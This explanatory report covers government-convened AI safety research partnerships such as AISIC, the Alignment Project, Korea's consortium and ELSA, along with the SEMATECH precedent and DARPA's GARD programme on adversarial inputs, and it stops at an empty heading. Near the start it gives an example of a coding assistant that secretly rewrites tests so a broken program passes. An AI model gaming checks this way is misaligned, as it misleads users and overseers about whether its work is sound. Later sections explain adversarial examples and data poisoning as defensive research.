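# Government-convened research consortia and grant partnerships on AI safety

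## What these arrangements are and why governments set them up

In a government-convened research partnership on AI safety, a public body brings together companies, universities, charities or other governments to study how to make artificial intelligence safe, or to pay others to study it. Several governments have set up such partnerships since 2022, and they vary widely in size and funding. The largest American one has had hundreds of member organisations and does not pay them, while a British-led one has few partners and over £27 million to give to researchers.

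Much of the research concerns alignment, making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. In a small case of misalignment, a coding assistant that cannot fix a program quietly rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The UK AI Security Institute thinks today's methods for training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for more capable future systems.

That institute (UK AISI) is one of several national AI safety institutes, which are technical offices that test AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later nine countries and the European Commission launched a joint body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and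 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Canada's institute kept its old name, and its initials are also CAISI.

### Three forms

A consortium is a standing group of organisations that sign common terms and contribute work, staff, data or money to shared research. The best-known one in this field is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched it in February 2024. The usual precedent is SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers from the late 1980s.

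A pooled fund combines money and computing resources from several funders and awards them as grants through one call for proposals. UK AISI's Alignment Project works this way.

In a managed programme, a government manager sets goals, pays selected teams and tests their results against milestones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, runs most of its work this way.

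| | Who pays | Who does the work | Who chooses it | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Members, often in staff time and data; sometimes the state adds cash | Members and the convening agency | The agency and members, usually in working groups | Whatever the membership agreement provides |
| Pooled fund | Governments, companies and charities | Researchers who win grants | Funders write the call; reviewers and advisers judge the bids | Normally the researchers' institutions |
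| Managed programme | One government agency | Teams that win a competition | The programme manager | Normally the teams, with a licence for the government |

### The contracts underneath

American law has the clearest terms for these arrangements. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own use, such as a testing tool built to its specification. It uses a grant to support work of public value in which it expects little involvement. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency's staff take a substantial part in the project. In all three, the government pays the researchers. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and the rules built on it, the researchers' employer can normally keep the rights to any inventions as long as the government gets a free licence.

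Congress created the Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA, in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do joint research with outsiders. The outside party may contribute money, staff, equipment and facilities, and the laboratory may contribute any of these except money. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), AISIC is open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and those it selects must sign a CRADA, which also contains the terms on intellectual property. Bodies that cannot legally sign one may get a separate agreement. A university that signs a CRADA gets no NIST money under the agreement, so someone else has to fund the time its researchers spend on consortium work.

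Looser still is the memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent that normally creates no enforceable duties.

### Why firms do too little by themselves

The standard economic argument for government involvement is that AI companies have too little incentive to fund safety research whose benefits spill over to their rivals, even though they are rich and employ their own safety researchers. A firm that works out how to detect deception in an AI model bears the whole cost of the research, but its rivals can use the method for free once it is public.

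Suppose there are three AI firms and three possible safety projects. Each project costs $6 million (an invented figure), and when one firm finishes a project, all three can use the result.

| Project | Cost | Value to each firm | Value to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a test for a fault that customers complain about | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| B: a method for spotting deceptive behaviour | 6 | 4 | 12 |
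| C: a theory with distant uses | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Project B shows the underinvestment. A firm that funds it alone spends $6 million and gets back $4 million, so no firm does, even though the three together would come out $6 million ahead. If they split the cost, each would pay $2 million and get back $4 million. If one firm stays out and the other two pay $3 million each, those two still come out $1 million ahead, while the third gets its $4 million for free. Each firm would therefore prefer to stay out and let the other two pay, but if two firms do this, the project won't go ahead.

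Project A will happen anyway, because any one firm would gain more from it than it costs. But if the firms keep their work secret until they finish, all three may run the project at once and spend a total of $18 million on a result that costs $6 million.

The firms have no reason to do project C, even as a group, but it may be worth doing once benefits to the public are counted. If the theory would spare people outside the industry $5 million of harm, its total value is $8 million, which is more than its cost. The three firms would still turn it down. A convenor who gets the firms to share costs can make B happen and improve the arrangement for A, but C needs outside money.

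The conclusion depends heavily on the middle column of the table, which officials never see. Plenty of alignment research is more like project A than project B, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask and the research therefore pays for itself. A ministry choosing between proposals has to guess which ones companies would have funded anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the research that happens only because of public money. A $6 million subsidy has no additionality if it goes to project A, but if it goes to project B, the whole project is additional.

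### Antitrust

The other argument for a government convenor is that competition law makes rivals nervous about meeting without one. In the United States, a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk for joint research but did not remove it. Under the act, courts weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and partners who notify the government of their venture may still have to pay actual damages, but not triple damages.

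The worry became a public dispute on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and asking the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). By the end of that week, four subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

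Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had already proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take data. Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) reported that senators had at one stage secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether to change the law. Schnabel and Crane (2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*) favour a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration, but Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance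 from the enforcement agencies.

This dispute is less relevant to research consortia than it looks, because the lawsuit and the Chamber's question are both about slowing products down. Consortia mostly stick to pre-competitive research, whose results rival firms can share without losing what they compete on, and agreeing on a common test method is very different from agreeing to delay a release. Having an official chair a meeting also doesn't make it lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices. Antitrust is a reason to want a convenor, but a weaker one than the spillovers.

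### Independence

Once a government convenes such a group, people ask whether its research is independent, and they may mean any of three things.

Independence from funders matters in choosing projects. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and an obvious use for its grants is to look for weaknesses in the kinds of systems those companies sell. Expert advisers guide the project's research focus, but how much they protect its independence depends on whether a backer can overrule them.

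Another is freedom from political direction, which a programme can lose even if it takes no money from industry. In May 2026 NIST renamed AISIC the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its work to include promoting US-developed AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Existing members did not have to reapply, but they did have to sign an amendment accepting the changes (NIST, 2026).

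NIST promises that its consortium's work will be open and transparent. But the CRADA statute lets a federal laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results of joint research for up to five years, so researchers who join need to check whether their agreement limits what they can publish.

### South Korea's consortium

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute, and launched a consortium at the same ceremony. According to the official release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea's AI Research Hub* (2024), the consortium's memorandum of understanding has 24 signatories. Thirteen are companies, including Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao and LG AI Research, six are universities, and five are research, policy or standards bodies. The list also includes the institute itself, bringing it to 25 names. The signatories agreed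 to work on policy research, shared technology and a framework for identifying, evaluating and reducing AI risks.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the ceremony that the institute would support Korean AI companies rather than regulate them, as The Korea Times (2024) also reported. Each member presented what it could contribute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The release gives no budget for the consortium, which seems to run on contributions in kind. The institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have about thirty. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that by October 2025 the institute expected sharply higher funding for 2026, though that money is for the institute rather than the consortium.

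The Korean design is unusually explicit about political direction. A diagram in Korea AISI's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* shows the consortium sending information and advice to the government, and the government sending back "policy direction guidance".

The institute is clearly active, but there is less evidence of the consortium's work. In March 2026, a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report included members' material on Korean law and technical trends, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). That November, in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, the director reviewed the institute's first two years. He cited safety evaluations for a national foundation-model project, checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use, and joint research with Singapore on testing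 AI agents. The interview does not mention the consortium. The director said the institute still lacks access to models before their release, because companies do not grant it simply because an evaluator wants it. He hopes to win that access, which a memorandum of understanding does not provide, through diplomacy and formal rules.

### The European Lighthouse

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is older than any of the safety institutes. It began on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members and is coordinated by CISPA, a German research centre for information security in Saarbrücken. The European Union put in about €7.5 million, and according to CISPA a further €2.5 million came from Britain and Switzerland. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists seven of the 26 members as partners based in those two countries, which explains the split, since both were outside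 the EU.

ELSA combines these forms, as a consortium that depends on a research grant and gives out small grants of its own. Its members had more say over their subjects than a DARPA team would, because they proposed the agenda themselves. It covers technical robustness, privacy, and human oversight of AI, with uses ranging from health to self-driving cars. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, reports over 220 papers that acknowledge ELSA, as well as a platform for benchmarks, a travel fund, and €60,000 each for twelve start-ups and small firms.

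Many of the 220 papers probably also drew on other grants and salaries, and some would have appeared without ELSA. Ten million euros over 220 papers is about €45,000 a paper, before subtracting the money for the start-ups. That is less than a German university pays to employ one researcher for a year.

Fifteen new members have taken the network past 40 institutions, according to the Modena ELLIS Unit's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members*. The Commission extended the network's original three years of funding by one year, to 31 August 2026. Slides from ELSA (2026), dated April, show that members were already seeking further funding, with one EU bid under review, a second in negotiation and a proposal to the German research ministry in preparation.

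## SEMATECH and the precedent of shared chip research

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a consortium of American chip makers that spent about $200 million a year on better ways of making chips. Fourteen companies joined at the start, in 1987 and 1988, and the Pentagon paid about half the cost until 1996. Most members kept paying after that, which is one reason the consortium is widely admired. Economists disagree about how much it achieved and whether it needed public money.

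### Japanese competition

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading producer of semiconductors. American firms still designed excellent chips, but their factories had fallen behind. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that American plants finished 80 to 90% of the silicon wafers they started, while Japanese plants finished 98%. He said Japanese plants also produced wafers two to three times as fast with the same equipment.

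*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that American chip makers spent about $2 billion a year on research but only 10 to 15% of it on manufacturing. Better manufacturing methods spread easily to competitors, so firms preferred to work on designs they could keep to themselves. This is the underinvestment problem described in the previous section. The companies that built the manufacturing equipment could have done the research instead, but many were too small to pay for much of it.

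The Pentagon worried about relying on foreign chips for its weapons. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, a February 1987 report by the Pentagon's advisers on the Defense Science Board played an important part in the decision to pay half of SEMATECH's costs.

The companies took the idea from Japan. In the late 1970s the Japanese government had put seed money into the VLSI (very large scale integration) project, joint research on manufacturing chips with very large numbers of components. People in Japan and the United States thought the project had greatly helped Japanese producers. Japan largely dropped the approach in the 1980s, then returned to it in the 1990s under the influence of SEMATECH.

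America's own record was mixed. In 1981 and 1982 the chip industry planned a joint effort called Operation Leapfrog, with some of the same goals as SEMATECH, but it failed when business boomed in 1983 and 1984. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of computer and electronics firms, did better. It attracted good researchers with long-term projects, and by 1987 a member had released a chip-design system that used MCC's work. But Webre reported that three members had left in 1986 and three more had given notice, mostly because of mergers and sales of businesses. MCC still had 17 members, six more than it started with.

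### The 1984 law

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 had made this kind of venture less risky by protecting companies from triple damages. Between January 1985 and early 1987, companies registered 59 cooperative ventures with the Justice Department under the act.

The 1984 act covered joint research but not joint production, which affected SEMATECH's design. An early plan included making chips for sale. After the organisers removed this, supporters argued that the act covered the consortium and that it needed no special exemption from Congress. SEMATECH's by-laws then barred it from selling chips. Congress extended the act to some joint production in 1993.

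Moore thought the legal change mattered a good deal. Before it, chip companies discussed their work only at certain conferences because they feared antitrust suits. Once they could talk within SEMATECH, they found they were all working on much the same problems, and they could avoid some duplication and dead ends.

### Dues, staff and control

SEMATECH's founding members included IBM, Intel, AT&T, Texas Instruments, Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and Micron. Together the members had about 80% of American chip-making capacity. Only US-owned firms could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese company with American operations. Flamm and Wang say it was NEC, while Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, say it was Hitachi.

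Each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. The cap was supposed to stop any one company from dominating, but together with the minimum it made membership cheapest, relative to sales, for the largest firms:

| Annual chip sales | Annual dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
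| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

Member companies also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the roughly 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, for between six and 30 months each. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH for much of the 1990s, told a National Academies meeting that companies had to be persuaded to send their best people and to reward them when they came back, because otherwise those people tended to leave for competitors.

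Congress expected to provide $100 million a year for five years, and the Defense Department assigned DARPA to oversee the money. DARPA sent people to board meetings but was not a member. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme because it wanted industry to lead. But before DARPA released money in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research.

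As another check, the law provided for an advisory council of business leaders and officials. In 1989, GAO found that the council could not yet do business because the Defense Secretary had not forwarded the names of seven industry members for appointment.

The members' net share may have been less than half, because some were federal contractors that could recover part of their SEMATECH contributions from the government as indirect costs. GAO suggested that Congress consider this when deciding how much to give.

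### From a shared factory to shared suppliers

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, mainly on building and running a factory to demonstrate advanced methods. It planned two production lines, one using IBM's memory-chip technology and the other using technology from AT&T. Some members expected to receive the next generation of chip technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Moore recalled that the consortium spent heavily on the production lines and made little progress. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

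In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the survival of the American equipment industry. SEMATECH made those suppliers its priority, reduced its work on manufacturing processes, and dropped the testing, assembly and packaging of finished chips. Projects with equipment makers took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million in 1989. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

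Rival chip makers could share work on equipment more easily. They competed partly on their manufacturing processes and had good reason to hide the details from rivals such as Intel or IBM, but they bought many of the same machines. If an etching machine kept breaking down, all of them wanted the supplier to fix it, and members could complain about it without revealing how they made their own chips. A common test would also save each company from running its own. Several members told GAO that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

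The suppliers needed the help because many were small firms with a single product, and they often lasted only as long as the industry needed that product. SEMATECH paid them to improve existing machines and develop new ones, and taught them quality control methods. In 1990 its members adopted guidelines for sharing their plans and performance data with important suppliers. Of 26 supplier executives whom GAO interviewed, 23 said relations with members had improved since then. However, GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two projects with principal suppliers were behind schedule.

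The weakness of the new approach was that suppliers wanted to sell their machines to everyone. SEMATECH at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and in 1991 the consortium replaced the ban by letting members order first, which gave them a lead of perhaps six to nine months. After that, suppliers could sell to anyone, including the Japanese companies that SEMATECH existed to compete with. This made it more tempting for other American firms to stay out of the consortium and wait for the equipment.

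### Departures and the end of federal money

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had abandoned its original purpose of developing processes for advanced chips and turned to giving cash to equipment companies. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the consortium's research may have been less useful to the firms that left.

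Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other smaller companies said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member chip makers, and most said cost was their main reason for not joining. These companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, though five of the ten executives thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry's competitive position at least moderately.

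Nobody had decided in 1987 what would justify ending the subsidy. GAO suggested several tests in 1992, including whether American firms had caught up with Japan in equipment, costs and yields (the share of chips that work). DARPA wanted to phase out SEMATECH's special funding and pay for individual projects that met military needs. SEMATECH's officials feared this would push the consortium towards research that companies could not use for a decade.

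Congress renewed SEMATECH's annual subsidy in 1993, but in mid-1994 the consortium announced that it would stop taking the money. Moore said that the industry no longer thought it appropriate to ask for it, which surprised people in Washington. Irwin and Klenow, however, mention reports of an implicit agreement in 1987 that the subsidy would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded, so the money might have run out anyway. The subsidy ended in fiscal year 1996, after the government had spent about $850 million.

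SEMATECH then opened to foreign companies. In 1999 it became International SEMATECH, and it later had eight American and five foreign members. One of Moore's disappointments with SEMATECH was that almost no new American chip companies had joined since the beginning.

### Did members do more research or less?

Irwin and Klenow describe two hypotheses about what SEMATECH did for its members. The "commitment" hypothesis is that SEMATECH bound them to pay for useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others. The "sharing" hypothesis is that it let them stop duplicating each other's research.

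Sharing fits research like project A in the previous section, which every firm would do anyway. A consortium that does it once for all its members lowers total spending, and a subsidy produces no additional research. Commitment fits research like project B, which no firm would fund alone. If a consortium gets its members to pay for it, total spending rises, and a subsidy can help keep them from dropping out.

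Irwin and Klenow turned the sharing hypothesis into a formula:

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

RE is a member's "effective" research, RI is what the member spends on its own research, and RS is the total that all members pay into SEMATECH. λ is the government's matching rate, which equals 1 for a dollar-for-dollar match. θ measures how well a dollar spent at SEMATECH replaces a dollar of the member's own research. If a member wants a fixed amount of effective research, it can cut its own spending as the consortium contributes more to that amount.

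To see which hypothesis fitted better, they compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes each year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1 to 1.8% of sales. Applying a rough middle value of 1.4% to 1991 sales, they put the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all the firms in their sample. They concluded that the result favoured the sharing hypothesis over the commitment hypothesis.

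Putting 1.4% into their formula gives a θ of about 0.09, assuming, as they did, 14 identical members that each paid 1% of sales with a full government match. On those assumptions, each dollar spent at SEMATECH replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or about $1.20 across all 14. Without the subsidy, the members would still have saved money, but only about 20 cents for each dollar they spent. This figure is rough, and because the largest members paid less than 1% of sales, the same 1.4% estimate would imply a larger saving.

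These numbers rest on thin evidence. The sample included only six of the 14 members, leaving out companies such as IBM and AT&T because chips were not their main business. Irwin and Klenow also had only non-members to compare members with, and SEMATECH may have changed how much non-members spent.

Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found errors, including that the published results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets had been swapped. For research as a share of sales, the estimate that weighted all firms equally should have been about -0.01 percentage points, which is essentially no effect, but it was published as -1.04. The estimate that gave more weight to firms with more assets still showed a fall of about 1.5% of sales. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms did not make or design semiconductors.

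When Flamm and Wang compared the six members only with other large, broad-based chip makers, the estimated fall in the members' research spending was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again in the weighted estimates when they added more specialised chip makers. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates stayed unstable. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced that spending somewhat.

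They also argued that a fall in spending could not settle whether the subsidy was justified. Shared research can make further research worthwhile. Suppose two companies must each complete three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, both products may become profitable, and each company may then begin research it would otherwise have skipped. Lower costs could also draw new companies into the industry, which would do research too. And society may gain more from an invention than the inventor does, even when competitors cannot copy it, because the inventor rarely captures its full value to customers.

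These objections seem right to me as far as they go, but they leave the subsidy without much positive evidence behind it.

The best evidence that the government's role mattered is the opinion of people who were involved. At the symposium where Moore spoke, a DARPA official asked whether SEMATECH would have formed without the government. Clark McFadden, the lawyer introducing the session, thought it unlikely, because federal participation gave the project urgency and made most companies feel they had to join. If he was right, public money did more to start the consortium than to keep it going.

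### Returns to members and the American recovery

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. They did not estimate the return to society or the effect on members' own research budgets. A high return to members would show that SEMATECH was a good investment for them, but it would also weaken the argument for a subsidy, since companies can pay for profitable research themselves.

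Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. John Horrigan's doctoral research, which Flamm and Wang summarise, examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Companies that both made chips and built them into their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialist chip makers such as Intel gained little. There was some evidence that non-members gained too, which suggests the benefits spread beyond the companies paying for them.

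American chip makers recovered much of their market share in the years after SEMATECH began, but three other changes occurred around the same time. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition. Demand also moved from memory chips, where Japan was strong, towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery. The timing supports their view, since profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work.

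GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* reached a similar view in 1992, finding it unclear how much credit the consortium deserved. SEMATECH was then on schedule to show that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment. That would bring the United States level with Japan in equipment, but the original goal was to regain world leadership, and Japanese factories still had better yields.

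Moore also accepted that there were many causes, but he thought the government had made a very good investment. He pointed out that Intel alone was paying more tax each quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH in total. This argument is weak because Intel might have paid much of that tax without SEMATECH.

### SEMATECH as a model for AI safety

People began recommending SEMATECH as a model almost at once. By 1989 some had proposed similar consortia in high-definition television and superconductivity, and in 1993 the economist Paul Romer cited SEMATECH as a prototype for industry boards that would fund widely useful research.

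Proposals for AI safety seem to draw more on the law behind SEMATECH than on the consortium itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) calls for leading AI companies to test one another's models, share safety incident reports and pool computing power. It suggests legislation based on existing frameworks for joint research. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cites the 1993 successor to the 1984 act and asks the antitrust agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition. Larger projects are usually compared with CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a "CERN for AI Safety" among the possible designs, but it proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western companies to build frontier AI.

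Whatever success SEMATECH had came under conditions that AI safety only partly shares. Its members all wanted better machines from the suppliers they shared. AI companies share suppliers too, but better computer chips would not make a model honest. A closer equivalent would be the small organisations that build safety tests, which a consortium could pay to develop tests for every company to use. The incentives would still differ, because chip makers could expect a better etching machine to increase their output, while a better safety test might show an AI company that it should delay a product.

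SEMATECH could also measure its progress. It planned to shrink the smallest features on a chip from 0.8 microns to 0.5 and then 0.35 (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and it could compare American yields with Japanese ones. Even so, GAO thought its original mission promised too much. Alignment research has no comparable measure of progress. A model may pass a test because it is safe or because the test misses a fault, and researchers often cannot tell which.

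Dues gave SEMATECH's members a reason to monitor its work, and their senior executives followed its projects and pressed for changes when important ones fell behind. AISIC's members contribute expertise, data or models instead of a share of their sales, so a company can join without risking much. A large AI developer could easily afford dues on SEMATECH's scale. At 1% of sales with a cap of $15 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would owe $15 million instead of $200 million.

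The biggest difference is who benefits. SEMATECH's members lowered their costs and got better machines, sometimes before their competitors could. Early access is harder to defend when the product is a safeguard. A chip maker that waits six months for a better machine loses some money, but when an AI company waits six months for a way to stop a dangerous fault, its users and other people bear some of the risk. There is already a related dispute over Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies share technical information and have access to an advanced AI model. According to a critical article in ProMarket, members can secure their systems before their rivals can, and the arrangement may break antitrust law.

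Some safety research would still suit a consortium like SEMATECH. Companies that run similar tests could save money by developing them together. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown some willingness to cooperate by carrying out a joint evaluation in 2025, though Lawfare notes that it covered only publicly released models. If a consortium took over such work, its members might reduce their own safety budgets, as SEMATECH's members seem to have reduced their research budgets. An outsider would then have to find out whether the members had stopped duplicating tests or were doing less safety work overall.

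GAO's main lesson from SEMATECH was that industry should lead, because companies know best what they need. That advice made sense for helping those companies compete, but it is riskier for research that may find faults in their products. Companies also have little reason to pay for work that mainly protects other people. SEMATECH's members kept paying after 1996 because they valued what they received. A safety consortium could do very useful work for the public and still lose its members as soon as government funding ended.

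## DARPA's GARD programme on deceptive inputs to AI

DARPA funds the work itself, so it does not have to persuade rival companies to join, pay dues and stay, as SEMATECH's organisers did. From about 2020 to 2024, its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) paid universities and companies to protect AI systems from inputs altered to fool them. The programme had numerical targets and a separate group to test what the researchers built. GARD produced useful testing tools, but there is little sign that it produced the general defences DARPA had asked for.

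### How small changes fool a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example pictures by the animal they show. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD for most of its duration, described a famous example of a deceptive input in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*. Researchers added a little noise to a picture of a panda, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon.

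Attackers can also alter physical objects. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an altered stop sign that anyone could still read but that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, says a well-designed sticker might make a program mistake a tank for a school bus. Attackers who can reach a system's training data may instead plant bad examples there, which researchers call poisoning.

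Faint noise can be enough to fool a classifier because many small changes add up. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies the brightness of each of a picture's 10,000 pixels by either +1 or −1, sums the results and labels the picture "panda" if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and one panda picture scores +15,000. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by two levels and brightens all the others by two. Each change lowers the total by 2, so together they lower it by 20,000, to −5,000. The classifier no longer labels the picture "panda", though hardly anyone would see a difference.

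Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 200, because the ups and downs would mostly cancel out. Real classifiers are much more complicated, but an attacker with full access can still calculate how each pixel affects the answer and push all of them in the harmful direction. DARPA left ordinary noise out of GARD because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by accident.

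### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever an attacker does within a stated limit. The limit might be that no pixel changes by more than eight levels. Without one, the attacker could simply replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. In symbols, a picture x with the correct label y counts towards robust accuracy only if

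f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in which no pixel moves by more than ε

where f is the classifier and ε is the limit.

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%. A tester then searches for changes that would make it mislabel those 950 pictures, and finds one for 500 of them. The remaining 450 give a robust accuracy of 45%. The true figure may be lower, because nobody can try every possible change. A tester who stopped after finding changes for 200 pictures would report 75% for the same classifier.

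Average accuracy can also overstate how well a defence works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports on a contest with 107 defences in its final round. The best ones classified over 90% of the altered images correctly on average across all the attacks, but no defence scored above 53.6% in its worst case. The worst case matters because an attacker would choose the method that works best against the defence they face.

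### What DARPA asked for

In February 2019, DARPA published its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. It described a field growing pessimistic as researchers kept finding ways around new defences, most of which worked only against particular attacks.

The most promising method was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. This can protect against any attack that stays within the chosen limit, but it was slow and did not protect against other kinds of changes. For example, a model trained to ignore faint noise may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object.

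DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack, and refused to fund work aimed only at specific attacks. It also wanted a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable, and a realistic way to test them. It planned to pay several teams to develop theory and defences, and one to build the testbed.

To score a defence, DARPA compared four accuracy figures. The percentages here are invented:

| | Situation | Accuracy |
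|---|---|---|
| N | No attack, no defence | 95% |
| P | Attack, no defence | 5% |
| B | Attack, existing defence | 45% |
| M | Attack, new defence | 70% |

One score, which DARPA called the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores:

(M − P) / (N − P) = 65 / 90 = 0.72

The other compares the new defence with the existing one:

(M − P) / (B − P) = 65 / 40 = 1.6

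So this defence restores 72% of what the attack took away, and 1.6 times as much as the existing defence does. DARPA raised the targets for both scores over three phases:

| Phase | Length | What the tests added | Image targets | Sound and video targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Single cameras or microphones | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of one kind, stronger attacks | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 10 |
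| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensors together, attackers who know the whole model | 0.95 and 3 | 0.95 and 100 |

The final targets were very ambitious, and some may have been impossible. In the invented example, a score of 3 against the existing defence would require an accuracy of 125%. A new defence can triple what the old one restores only if the old one restores less than a third of the loss. For sound and video, the target of 100 could be met only if existing defences restored less than 1% of the loss. DARPA may have believed this, since it said there were no published defences against physical attacks on audio systems.

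Neither score measures how much a defence worsens performance when nobody is attacking. If this defence lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 75%, users would get 20 more wrong answers for every 100 ordinary pictures, but both scores would stay the same. DARPA also planned to look at other measures, including false alarms and computing requirements.

### Money and teams

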